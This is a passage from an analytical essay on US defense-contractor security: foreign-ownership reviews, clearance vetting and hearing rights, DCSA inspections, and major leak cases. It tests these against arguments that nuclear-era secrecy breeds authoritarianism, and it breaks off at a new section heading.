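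In *United States Suppliers*, BAE Systems claims a "long history of successful compliance" and says the agreement lets it work on some of the country's most sensitive programs. Its continued place among the largest contractors suggests that the Pentagon is satisfied. But BAE has unusually strong reasons to comply, since losing its clearance would endanger billions of dollars in sales, so it is an easier test of such agreements than a small company with an impatient investor.

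DCSA must find a company ineligible if no agreement would be enough to restrain its foreign owner, and a cleared company that refuses to negotiate loses its clearance. In rare cases, however, a company that cannot or will not restrain its owner can still receive limited access for a single contract if an agency considers it essential to that contract and accepts the risk.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials reject a company or an agreement fails. The government uses the available exemptions from freedom-of-information law to withhold Standard Form 328 when a company submits it in confidence, and a rejected company has little reason to publicize the rejection. Successful arrangements such as BAE's are much easier to find, so the public record probably makes the agreements look more reliable than they are.

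### Extending the reviews to unclassified work

The rules on foreign ownership have had little effect on companies that handle no classified information. A rule the Pentagon proposed on 7 May 2026 would change that (Federal Register 2026). It would carry out Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, in which Congress ordered ownership disclosures for Pentagon contracts above $5 million. An instruction from the Department of Defense (2024) had already set the policy inside the Pentagon. The Pentagon argues that foreign adversaries have used ownership stakes to reach sensitive but unclassified information and technology.

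A bidder would file Standard Form 328 even for unclassified work, and contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's database listed the company as "eligible". DCSA would assess the owners and recommend measures, and the office that needs the work would decide whether to require them. The company would have 90 days to implement any required measures. It would have three business days to report a change that might bring it under foreign influence, and would have to apply the same conditions to subcontracts above $5 million.

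The rule is not yet final. *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, which the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings published after the comment period closed on 6 July, notes that the rule's effective date and its treatment of existing contracts are still undecided.

Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* puts the rule's reach at 38,000 contractors, and Pillsbury, a law firm, calls it "a nearly 20-fold expansion". The first figure rounds up the Pentagon's estimate of 37,740, which is much less reliable than it looks. The Pentagon started with the 3,774 companies that, in an average year, win awards above $5 million outside purely commercial procedures. It assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each bidder, and multiplied the three numbers. The result leaves out the bidders and counts a subcontractor twice if it works for two of them. It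 also assumes every subcontract is above $5 million. Some of these companies already have clearances and would file the form even without the rule.

Even if the true number is half as large, DCSA will struggle to keep up. GAO found that the agency added 42 headquarters posts in fiscal year 2025, partly to vet more companies under a new legal duty. The Pentagon's estimate works out to about 900 companies for each new post. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) warns of delays to purchases and disruption to company sales and investments. The industry coalition CODSIA (2026) supports the aim of protecting the defense industry. The Pentagon estimates that 57 percent of the affected companies are small businesses, and its calculations leave out the cost of separating them from foreign owners.

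Langdon Winner worried that controls built for the most dangerous technologies would spread to the rest of society. Some of that spread is under way, since the proposal, which Congress ordered, would apply the program's form, database and restrictions on owners to companies that have no access to secrets.

But the rule would extend only the controls on ownership. It would not make any information secret or require background checks on employees. A company could avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon. The Pentagon also published its draft and received 36 public comments. Requiring a parts supplier to disclose its shareholders is very different from the surveillance of ordinary citizens that Hayes and Jungk feared.

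The vague trigger is a better reason for concern. A classified contract specifies which information is secret, whereas the proposed rule refers to a possible risk to national security or to "sensitive data, systems, or processes", which could describe much ordinary business. Commercial products and services are exempt, but a senior official whom the Pentagon has not yet named could bring a commercial contract under the rule by finding such a risk.

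The Pentagon also uses the form outside classified work, for small-business research awards and a cybersecurity certification program. Under its instructions, universities must report how many foreign graduate students from each country are in the school or degree program that does the government work, without naming them. Most of those students will never have access to classified information.

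## How contractors' employees are vetted and what they can appeal

Ayres and Jungk expected nuclear industry workers to lose their privacy before anyone else. The closest American equivalent is the staff of cleared contractors, who let the government look into their debts, families and past in return for certain jobs. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that about 948,000 industry employees were in the government's continuous vetting system in September 2026. This is the most recent count of cleared contractor staff, though some of them may not currently be using classified information. They make up well under 1 percent of the American labour force.

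### From the questionnaire to the decision

An investigation begins when an employer requests a clearance for someone whose job needs one. The employee fills in Standard Form 86, which covers ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as relatives, close foreign contacts, foreign travel, arrests, drug use, debts and some mental health conditions. It also covers membership of groups devoted to terrorism or to overthrowing the government by force. Lying on the form is a federal crime, and a lie about an old drug offence can do an applicant more harm than the offence. The government has begun to replace the form with a simpler one, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire.

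Investigators then check police, court and credit records. For a Secret clearance they do little else unless something needs explaining. For Top Secret, an investigator also interviews the applicant and talks to colleagues, neighbours and sometimes a former spouse. In fiscal year 2026 DCSA charges agencies $455 for a standard Secret investigation and $5,890 for a Top Secret one. In *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, Justin Overbaugh (2026) told Congress as DCSA's acting director that the agency carried out 426,400 Secret investigations and 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, for government and industry together.

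The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the government, estimates in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80 percent of workers undergoing federal vetting start work on a preliminary decision, before their investigation ends. That decision is based on a form that raises no concerns, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. The council had data from only about half of the agencies.

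A DCSA adjudicator compares the finished file with thirteen guidelines. In their 2017 edition these cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime;
- the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers.

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, unpaid debts count for less if a divorce caused them and the person has been paying them off. The adjudicator must consider the applicant's life as a whole but resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

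Most of these questions concern the risk of betrayal, as bounded secrecy requires. A person with large debts, for example, has a reason to sell secrets. The form has no questions about union membership or conversations with reporters, which Kerr-McGee's managers did ask about. The guideline on foreign influence is harder on blameless people. If an engineer is close to parents who live in China, that counts against the engineer because Chinese officials could threaten the parents.

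### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. In May 2026 DCSA (2026) announced that it would no longer require these reinvestigations for contractor staff. Automated searches of criminal, financial and other records now run for as long as a person remains eligible for a clearance. Under new guidance from DCSA (2026), everyone must also submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

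An FBI service called Rap Back adds arrests to these searches. The FBI keeps an employee's fingerprints and alerts DCSA when their criminal record changes. After a pilot, DCSA (2026) set 1 April 2026 as the date to start enrolling the wider contractor workforce, beginning with employees whose fingerprints it has held since May 2018. It will then enrol those whose prints have been with the FBI since June 2010, and finally everyone else. Employers must give cleared staff the FBI's notices about the service, but staff do not have to sign anything. SAIC's *The FBI's Next Generation Identification (NGI) Rap Back Program* (2026), a large contractor's notice to its employees, describes enrolment as mandatory and mentions changes to civil as well as criminal records. In practice, an employee who objects can only give up the clearance, and would probably lose the job too.

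The searches produce far more alerts than threats. According to Jamison, the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk and 2 percent high-risk. The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA's backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. A manager at the contractor MANTECH complained in September that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions. An unresolved alert does not give these employees the right to a hearing, because it is not a decision to revoke a clearance.

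The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rates the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor", largely because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Thirty-nine agencies already use a software service that decides simpler cases without manual review, and DCSA plans to issue more interim Secret clearances through automated rules. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the matter to a human.

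The government bears most of the risk when software wrongly approves someone, but the employee bears most of it when the software wrongly flags them. Employees who reach a hearing can challenge the records behind a flag, but they cannot do so while waiting for an official to look at it.

Continuous vetting is also spreading to people who handle no secrets. Overbaugh told Congress that federal workers outside national security jobs would come under the same monitoring system, because they too could do damage through misconduct. The Performance Accountability Council plans to offer it for low-risk positions by September 2027 and to enrol the full population a year later. This is a clearer case of the spread that Winner feared than the new ownership rules are, because the method was developed for people who handle secrets. So far it covers only people who work for the government or its contractors.

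Background investigation files can put the people in them at risk. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen sensitive data on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which ran background investigations at the time. About 1.8 million of them had never applied for an investigation and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which had taken over the investigations, still had not fully put privacy controls in place.

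### Greene v. McElroy

Contractor employees owe their right to a hearing largely to William Greene, an aeronautical engineer. He joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO) in 1937 and became its general manager and a vice president. ERCO made equipment for the armed forces, and its contracts required it to bar people without clearances from its premises. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy told the company that Greene's access to secrets was "inconsistent with the best interests of National Security", and ERCO dismissed him six days later.

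The government suspected Greene of Communist associations and sympathies. Annenberg Classroom's *Ability To Practice Chosen Profession Cannot Be Taken Away Without Due Process* notes that much of the suspicion concerned his former wife. Officials also held his visits to the Soviet embassy against him. Greene said he had gone there to sell ERCO's products, and the company's executives supported him. A review board had considered similar allegations in 1952 and let him keep a clearance.

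Greene got a hearing a year after he lost his job. The government called no witnesses. The board relied on confidential reports of what people had told investigators. Greene could not read the reports or question the informants or the investigators. He did not know who had accused him, so he could not show that an accuser was mistaken or held a grudge. The board upheld the decision. Greene could no longer find work as an aeronautical engineer and became an architectural draftsman. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400.

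Greene sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for him on narrow grounds in *Greene v. McElroy* in June 1959, by eight votes to one. It held that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away a person's job without letting the person confront and cross-examine the accusers. The government argued that Congress had approved the program by funding it, but the Court required more explicit approval. It called the procedure constitutionally questionable but did not decide whether the Constitution forbade it. Justice Tom Clark dissented, arguing that nobody has a constitutional right to see the government's military secrets.

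Greene then asked for his lost pay. The Pentagon took well over a year to refuse. It offered to consider the claim under a new regulation, which would have required him to show that he deserved a clearance at that time, although he no longer wanted one. The Supreme Court ruled for him again in 1964, nearly eleven years after his dismissal. Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote that Greene was entitled to compensation under the rules in force when he made the claim, and the Court sent the case back to a lower court to settle the amount.

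In 1961 the Court showed the limits of the first ruling when it upheld a military commander's decision to bar a cafeteria cook from her workplace without a hearing. The commander had acted within the authority that Congress gave him to protect government buildings, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Government Employment Can Be Denied Without Hearing*. The Court also reasoned that the cook had lost access to only one site and could work elsewhere, whereas Greene had lost his profession.

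### The hearing since 1960

President Dwight Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865 in February 1960, less than eight months after Greene's first victory. The order gave the Pentagon the authority the Court had found it lacked, but required it to offer contractor employees a proper hearing in most cases. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) runs these hearings under a Pentagon directive.

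Suppose an engineer at the drone-boat sensor start-up ran up $40,000 in unpaid debts during a divorce, and a DCSA adjudicator is unwilling to approve his clearance. The case would go as follows:

1. DCSA prepares a statement of reasons that lists each debt and the guideline it falls under. DOHA's lawyers check the statement before the engineer receives it.
2. The engineer has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation in writing, under oath. He also chooses between a hearing and a decision on the documents alone.
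3. If he asks for a hearing, a DOHA administrative judge takes the case and gives him at least 15 days' notice. He may bring a lawyer, but the government does not pay for one.
4. At the hearing, a government lawyer must produce evidence for any allegation the engineer denies, usually from credit reports in a case like this. The engineer can cross-examine witnesses, call his own and testify.
5. The engineer must then persuade the judge that a clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest. He might show that the divorce caused the debts and that he has kept to a repayment plan.
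6. The judge decides for or against him on each allegation and on the clearance as a whole, in a written decision that DOHA publishes without his name.
7. Either side has 15 days to appeal to a panel of DOHA's Appeal Board. The panel looks for errors in the judge's decision and accepts no new evidence.

If the engineer loses, he generally has to wait a year before reapplying. Under the order, a refusal is not a finding of disloyalty, though a future employer may treat it as one.

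Greene would have fared much better under these rules, but they still allow some secret evidence. The government can use a statement from a witness whom the employee cannot question if the witness is a confidential intelligence source whose exposure would substantially harm the national interest. It can also do so if the witness is dead, too ill to attend or absent for another reason that the head of the department accepts. The employee receives a summary, and the judge must take into account that nobody cross-examined the witness. The head of a department can also personally deny a clearance without the usual hearing by finding that national security does not permit one, and that finding is final under the order. Access to compartmented intelligence falls under separate rules with weaker rights of appeal.

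According to NISPPAC, DOHA's director, Perry Russell-Hunter, told the program's March 2026 advisory meeting that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end in the person's favour. That figure includes everyone with an uneventful file, so it doesn't show an employee's chances at a contested hearing. He also said that over the previous year DOHA reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons and rejected 90, or nearly 9 percent, because they were factually or legally inaccurate.

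These rejections are evidence that DOHA overrules security officials, and does so before an employee has to hire a lawyer. DOHA reports to the Pentagon's general counsel rather than to DCSA, but it is less independent than a court because it belongs to the same department as DCSA and the Secretary appoints its judges.

Contractor employees have stronger hearing rights than soldiers and the Pentagon's own civilian staff. Russell-Hunter told the meeting that the department was trying to give both groups the protections that contractor employees had received for 65 years.

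### Party membership and sexual orientation

A fair hearing is of little use to someone the government excludes for belonging to a certain group, because that person may agree with the government on every fact. Two later cases about such exclusions had opposite results.

Eugene Robel was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and a member of the Communist Party. A 1950 law made it a crime for members of certain Communist organizations to work in any "defense facility", and the Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard as one in 1962. Robel kept working there, and prosecutors charged him under the law. He had worked at the shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without hiding his membership or causing trouble.

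In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down this part of the law by six votes to two because it violated the First Amendment right of association. The ban applied to active and passive members, whether or not they supported the party's unlawful aims or had sensitive jobs. Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that Congress could keep dangerous people out of sensitive positions, but only through a narrower law. He noted that the Pentagon already screened people in private industry who needed access to secrets.

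Gay employees had no such success. Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for exclusion from federal employment, and officials applied similar reasoning to contractors' employees. In the 1980s the Pentagon still put gay applicants from industry through an expanded investigation and an extra review, which could delay a clearance by months or longer. High Tech Gays, an organization of gay workers in Silicon Valley, sued the Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office (DISCO), which handled the applications.

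A federal judge ruled for the group in 1987, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in *High Tech Gays v. DISCO* (1990), holding that the policy needed only a rational basis. The court accepted the Pentagon's argument that Soviet intelligence tried to recruit or blackmail gay people, and it did not require proof that they were more likely to betray secrets. The blackmail argument was especially weak for openly gay applicants, since their employers already knew what a blackmailer would threaten to reveal. Official discrimination also made blackmail easier by giving other gay employees a reason to hide their sexuality.

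In 1995 President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12968 barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in decisions about access to classified information. It also forbade officials to judge a person's suitability by sexual orientation alone, and the 2017 guidelines repeat that rule.

### Egan and the courts

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a government employee, but it shaped the law for contractors too. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State where every job was sensitive. The Navy denied him a clearance because he had convictions for assault and a gun offence, had failed to disclose earlier gun convictions and had a history of drinking problems. It then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal body that hears civil servants' appeals.

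The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not examine whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. It could check only whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and followed the required procedures, and whether Egan could have moved to a job that did not involve secrets. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". A clearance decision is a prediction about a person's future behaviour, and he thought outsiders were poorly placed to judge how much risk an agency should accept. The ruling left Congress free to authorise such reviews.

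Two years later a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a contractor's employee in *Dorfmont v. Brown*. Courts can still check whether an agency followed its own procedures, and they hear some constitutional claims, but they will not normally decide whether an employee deserved the clearance. In practice, then, DOHA's Appeal Board is the last body that will look at our indebted engineer's finances.

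### How much the corrections are worth

On a favourable reading, the system corrected its own abuses. Greene won in court and received compensation, and his case led to hearings for contractor employees, which most of them can still get. Robel's case supports this reading even more strongly, because the law extended beyond people with access to secrets to anyone who worked at a designated site, and the Court stopped that expansion on constitutional grounds. If contractor vetting is a fair comparison, this record is very hard to reconcile with Hayes's claim that nuclear security must lead to authoritarianism.

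The system can also be read less favourably, given how long the corrections took and who made them. Official policy treated gay people as security risks for 42 years, from Eisenhower's order to Clinton's, and the courts did not end it. The change did nothing for people whose careers had already suffered. The hearing and the ban on discrimination rest largely on executive orders, which a later president can amend. Presidents have also used clearances for other purposes. In 2025, for example, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at law firms he considered hostile.

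The second reading fits Ayres's more modest prediction about the courts, because in *Egan* the Supreme Court declined to weigh the employee's interests against the danger. But the pressure he described has not made treatment steadily harsher. Contractor employees have better protection against anonymous accusers and discrimination than in 1953, although the government now monitors their records more closely.

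The hearing protects employees much better against false accusations than against unfair criteria. If DCSA confuses an engineer with another man of the same name, a hearing will probably clear him. An engineer with parents in China has a harder case, because she agrees with the government about the facts. She can argue that her ties to the United States outweigh the risk, and she may win. If she loses, a court is unlikely to ask whether people with relatives in China betray secrets more often.

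## Inspections, leaks and how well the secrets have been kept

The government learns something about the people who handle secrets by vetting them, but DCSA has to inspect a firm to learn whether it locks its safes, limits access and keeps classified files off ordinary computers. DCSA carries out far fewer of these inspections, called security reviews, than Pentagon policy requires.

### What happens in a security review

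DCSA's field inspectors, called industrial security representatives, conduct the reviews. According to GAO, one representative can review a small firm with no classified material on its premises in a day. A large site takes longer and may need specialists to examine its classified computer systems. Pentagon policy sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for firms that store classified material or have a foreign-ownership agreement, and every 18 months for all others. DCSA can schedule a review earlier or later depending on risk.

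According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, inspectors compare the firm's procedures with the operating manual. They discuss how a spy might approach that firm and whether its defences would work, and they check that it has fixed the problems found in the last review. DCSA's *Security Review* also describes short-notice reviews, in which a firm that DCSA has reason to prioritize gets 24 to 72 hours to prepare.

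DCSA then rates the firm superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. The rating depends first on compliance with the manual, but also on management's support for security, employees' awareness of it and the firm's part in the wider security community.

Suppose a representative visits the start-up that makes sensors for spotting drone boats, and brings a specialist because the start-up now runs a classified computer. They find that the company never reported an engineer's trip abroad and that its access list still includes someone who left the project months ago. Neither mistake has exposed a secret, so the start-up would probably be rated satisfactory or better and would agree on fixes with DCSA in writing within 15 days. A marginal rating would lead to a formal compliance review within 120 days, and an unsatisfactory rating would lead to one within 30.

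If the specialist had found the classified computer connected to the internet, DCSA could have invalidated the facility clearance, and revoked it if the start-up did not fix the problem. GAO does not report how many clearances DCSA invalidates or revokes, so it is hard to tell how seriously firms need to take the threat.

DCSA rates 99 percent of facilities in "general conformity", meaning that reviewers found no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues. A rating that almost every facility receives does little to identify the firms most likely to lose secrets, though nearly all contractors may be careful because they have contracts to lose. DCSA also treats the review as a collaboration to solve problems, which probably makes firms more willing to admit mistakes but may make inspectors more reluctant to give a bad rating.

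### The audit of April 2026

GAO studied the program from October 2024 to April 2026. It collected DCSA's figures on spending, staff and reviews for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, and took the counts of violations and vulnerabilities from a September 2025 DCSA spreadsheet. In the spring of 2025 it held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about a quarter of the regional workforce. Each of the four regions had one group of industrial security representatives, one of computer specialists and counterintelligence agents, and one of managers.

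GAO did not test any contractor's security itself, so its study relies on DCSA's records and employees. GAO judged the data reliable after interviewing DCSA about its controls. It counted a group as reporting a theme if even one participant raised it, so a complaint from all 12 groups may have come from only 12 people.

All 12 groups wanted more staff, as one would expect from employees of a stretched agency, but their descriptions of contractors are harder to dismiss. In six groups, participants linked poor annual self-inspections with problems that DCSA later found. Several said that firms "pencil whip" these inspections, filling in the form without doing the work. Participants in six groups also said that many insider-threat programs were ineffective. A five-person company told one inspector "we look at each other and that's it" when asked about its program.

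DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, up from $102.8 million in 2023, partly because it was paying for a new computer system. It had 479 people working on industrial security, including 329 in the field, only ten more field staff than in 2021. In the years up to 2023, DCSA spent $1.2 to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people, more than ten times what it spent on overseeing firms.

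### How often the inspectors come

DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, an average of one every 2.7 years for each of the roughly 12,500 cleared facilities. It had almost stopped doing reviews during the pandemic, completing 49 in 2021, but recovered to 3,618 in 2023 and 4,692 in 2024.

The baseline policy requires about 9,700 reviews a year, with one-third of facilities due every 12 months and two-thirds every 18 months. This averages one review per facility every 15 months, but the actual interval is about twice that.

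The audit lists 12,519 cleared facilities under DCSA's oversight in fiscal year 2023, but only 9,611 were due for a review that year, because a firm on an 18-month schedule can go a whole fiscal year without one. The 3,618 reviews of 2023 equal 29 percent of all cleared facilities and 38 percent of those due. These different totals probably explain why DCSA wrote in June 2023 that it had the resources to oversee 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industry, while the summary on GAO's website puts the share of required inspections completed at less than 40 percent. If about as many facilities were due in 2025, DCSA reached roughly 48 percent of them, so the website's figure fits 2023 better than 2025.

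These averages also combine very different firms. About 5,000 facilities have non-possessing clearances, no classified computers on site and no foreign-ownership problem. DCSA assigns them to a national centre that works remotely and conducted about 100 reviews in fiscal year 2025. If all the other reviews went to the remaining 7,500 facilities, those facilities were each reviewed about once every 20 months on average. This figure is much closer to the baseline and more relevant to documents in a contractor's safe.

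The remote centre is still a weak point. Participants in all 12 focus groups criticized it, and one said of the facilities assigned to it that "every one of them is a mess". DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews for fiscal year 2026, with eight employees on loan from the regions. Even at 1,200 a year, the centre would need more than four years to reach every firm. Remote reviews may also miss a lot. Participants in eight groups called on-site visits critical, and one estimated that 90 percent of the deviations inspectors find come from these visits.

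DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. A firm that would have had four vulnerabilities at an on-time review would have six to ten if the review were a year late. If the growth compounds, as the officials suggested, it would have nine to 25 after two years. The audit gives this estimate without the underlying data, and DCSA had a budget request to defend. Firms whose reviews run late may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the delay. Still, participants in 10 of the 12 focus groups agreed that long gaps between reviews increase the risk, and a company could plausibly grow careless when reviews are infrequent.

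In 2023 DCSA asked for enough money to meet the whole requirement, including funds to pay for 436 more inspectors, computer specialists and field supervisors. By September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees DCSA had approved none of its proposals. Officials there said the request was poorly tied to policy requirements and lacked data. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO a plan that includes moving existing staff into industrial security and revising the timetable for reviews. The plan is due to be completed by the end of September 2027. All four of GAO's recommendations remain open.

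A revised timetable could be sensible if it sends inspectors more often to the firms with the most dangerous secrets. It could also make the figures look better without any more inspections, because DCSA completes a larger share of the required reviews when the Pentagon requires fewer.

### What the inspectors record

DCSA defines a security violation as a breach of the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. It recorded 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, nearly 60 percent were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, as when an employee types a secret figure into an ordinary email. Another 11.5 percent involved improper storage, and the rest included unauthorized disclosures, physical losses and improper transfers.

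Contractors reported most of these violations themselves, so a rising total might mean that security is getting worse or that firms are becoming more honest. The seemingly low rate of one violation for every 15 facilities is also hard to interpret, because a firm that reports nothing may be careful, inattentive or afraid of the consequences. The total is a poor measure of harm, since a paragraph stored on the wrong laptop for an hour and a lost hard drive full of designs each count as one violation.

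DCSA closed 576 of the 815 by the end of the year, after 67 days on average. The other 239 had been open for about 101 days by then. Speed matters for spills because any hacker who breaks into an unclassified network can reach a secret stored there, and the investigation establishes how far the secret spread.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. DCSA counted 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025, 78 percent of which had been open for 90 days or less. The count covers only those unrepaired on one date, not all those inspectors found during the year. The largest category was faulty procedures, at 22.4 percent, followed by training and briefings at 19.8 percent. Failures in deciding who may see what, which is central to need-to-know, made up 15.7 percent, and computer security 10.8 percent.

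Much of this is paperwork, and some of it is trivial. But a missing travel report can hide the first contact with a foreign intelligence service, and an out-of-date access list can let an employee keep reading files after changing jobs. Inspectors try to correct such problems before an employee exploits them.

### Four losses

The largest known losses look very different from the typical violation in DCSA's figures. Two of these losses involved employees of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

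Edward Snowden had been with Booz Allen for less than three months when he gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013, many of them Top Secret. He had started copying files the year before, while working for another contractor, Dell. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, far more than newspapers published. He held a valid clearance, so vetting had failed to predict what he would do. Need-to-know also failed, because his work on the NSA's computers gave him access to files far beyond his own tasks. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its newest leak-detection software at the Hawaii site where he worked.

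Harold Martin took secrets home for about twenty years while working for at least seven contractors. The FBI arrested him in August 2016 after searching his house, shed and car in Maryland, where agents found stacks of paper and about 50 terabytes of data. Some of the material was Top Secret. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to unlawfully keeping national defense information and received a nine-year prison sentence. Prosecutors did not show that he had given anything to anyone. Secure buildings are supposed to stop people from carrying secrets out, but this most basic safeguard failed, and no change of employer or clearance renewal exposed what he was doing.

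Both men took material from the government's own premises or networks. Even a perfect inspection of Booz Allen's offices would not have stopped them, because the NSA controlled the computers and access to the buildings. Their cases are evidence of poor vetting of contractor staff and lax controls at the agency, but much weaker evidence that a private firm cannot guard secrets on its own site.

In June 2018, The Washington Post reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into a company under contract to the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island that January and February. They took 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could launch, and information on sensors and submarine radio rooms. The contractor had kept the data on an unclassified network, though officials told the newspaper that it might count as classified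 when combined.

The line between classified and unclassified information therefore failed as a safeguard. Officials had left material unclassified that was valuable to China as a collection, and the network's defences were too weak to keep hackers out. At that time, contractors largely vouched for their own unclassified cybersecurity. In November 2025 the Pentagon began to phase in a certification program that requires outside assessments for some of the more sensitive contracts. Every loss of unclassified data strengthens the case for extending controls to more firms, and the same pressure lies behind the proposed ownership rule.

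The fourth case comes closest to the kind of betrayal that security officers worry about. L3Harris Trenchant makes tools for breaking into phones and computers, and sells them to the US government and close allies. Its former general manager, an Australian named Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold at least eight components of these tools to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department estimated the company's loss at $35 million.

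Williams had broad access to the company's secure network and copied the tools to a portable drive. When Trenchant learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the inquiry, according to court documents. Need-to-know and internal monitoring both failed because the same man had broad access and was trusted to investigate the leak. Stealing trade secrets is a crime whether or not the material is classified, so the conviction does not establish whether any of it was.

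In three of these four cases, the person involved (Snowden, Martin or Williams) used access he had been given. Most of the violations that DCSA records, by contrast, are accidents. A reviewer who spends a few days a year at a firm can check whether it has an insider-threat program much more easily than whether a trusted manager is honest. More frequent reviews would reduce carelessness, but they would probably have done little to stop these three men.

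### Thefts that nobody has found

The NSA might have taken much longer to identify Snowden if he had not revealed himself. Martin went undetected for about two decades, and Williams kept selling tools after his company knew about a leak. These cases came to light, but a spy who copied files for ten years, told nobody and retired would appear in DCSA's figures as a good employee at a firm with a satisfactory rating.

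Researchers in other fields sometimes estimate what they have missed by comparing two independent searches, but this would not work here because the searches for spies are not independent. Suppose American sources inside a foreign spy service told counterintelligence agents about ten thefts, and DCSA's inspectors had already found five of them. That would suggest that inspectors detect about half of all thefts, but a careful spy avoids both searches, and the agencies share leads. The government would have to keep most of the figures secret anyway, because foreign services could learn from them which of their operations had been discovered.

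A 2024 DCSA overview, which GAO cites, warned that too few people and poor technology gave adversaries opportunities to operate undetected at classified industrial sites. DCSA also identified thousands of incidents in 2023 that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain information or technology illegally from cleared firms. Contractors' reports of suspicious contacts are a main source for such counts, so the counts also depend on employees noticing something. They include only the attempts that were noticed and cannot be used to calculate how often foreign attempts succeed.

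A comparison with government-run sites would be more useful for the nuclear-state thesis. If private firms lost secrets at the same rate as government laboratories and bases, private ownership would not be the weak point. No published figure would settle this. DCSA's count covers contractors, and other agencies inspect their own offices, so a fair comparison would need the same definition of a violation and a similar effort to find them. It would also need a rule for classifying people like Snowden, who was employed by a company when he copied files from a government network.

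Direct government employment does not guarantee secrecy. Aldrich Ames spied for Moscow inside the CIA for nine years, and Robert Hanssen did so inside the FBI, on and off, for more than twenty. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to an online chat group. A handful of cases on each side cannot show whether government employees or contractors keep secrets better.

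### Whether the protection is adequate

Whether the contractor program protects its secrets well enough to count against the nuclear-state thesis depends on how much damage a single loss can do.

There is a fair case that the protection is good enough for most military secrets. The government can change a code after a spy steals it, and a software maker can repair the flaw that a stolen hacking tool exploits. Many designs also lose their value as weapons age. Losing secrets is expensive and sometimes deadly, but a country can absorb a number of such losses, and the United States has evidently done so while keeping a large military advantage in many fields. A program that delays thieves and catches some of them is therefore useful even if others escape.

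The same record is not reassuring for secrets or materials that could destroy a city if stolen even once, the kind of hazard Hayes and Ayres were writing about. A program that recorded 815 violations in a year and fell far short of its own inspection schedule has not shown the reliability such hazards require, even if every violation was harmless. The absence of a known catastrophe also proves little, because most cleared contractors never hold anything that could cause one.

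The reason for the shortfall weakens the thesis in another way, though. DCSA missed its inspections because the Pentagon declined to pay for several hundred more staff, not because a court protected the contractors' rights or voters objected. Those inspectors would have visited companies that had agreed to inspection, so hiring them would not have made ordinary citizens less free. The government could therefore buy at least some of the missing security without authoritarian measures, and democracy does not explain why that part is missing.

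Trusted insiders are a harder problem, because better protection against them does mean closer surveillance of people. Since 2016 the government has required contractors to run insider-threat programs, and continuous vetting has followed. Searching everyone who leaves a secure building, or recording every file an engineer opens, would go further. These measures restrict the privacy of employees who accepted access to secrets, so they can stay within bounded secrecy, and they would support Ayres's prediction more than Hayes's. But nobody has shown how much surveillance would have stopped Martin or Williams, so it is unclear from this record whether a program that reliably stopped such people would be as limited as the present one.

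## What courts, Congress and whistleblowers can check

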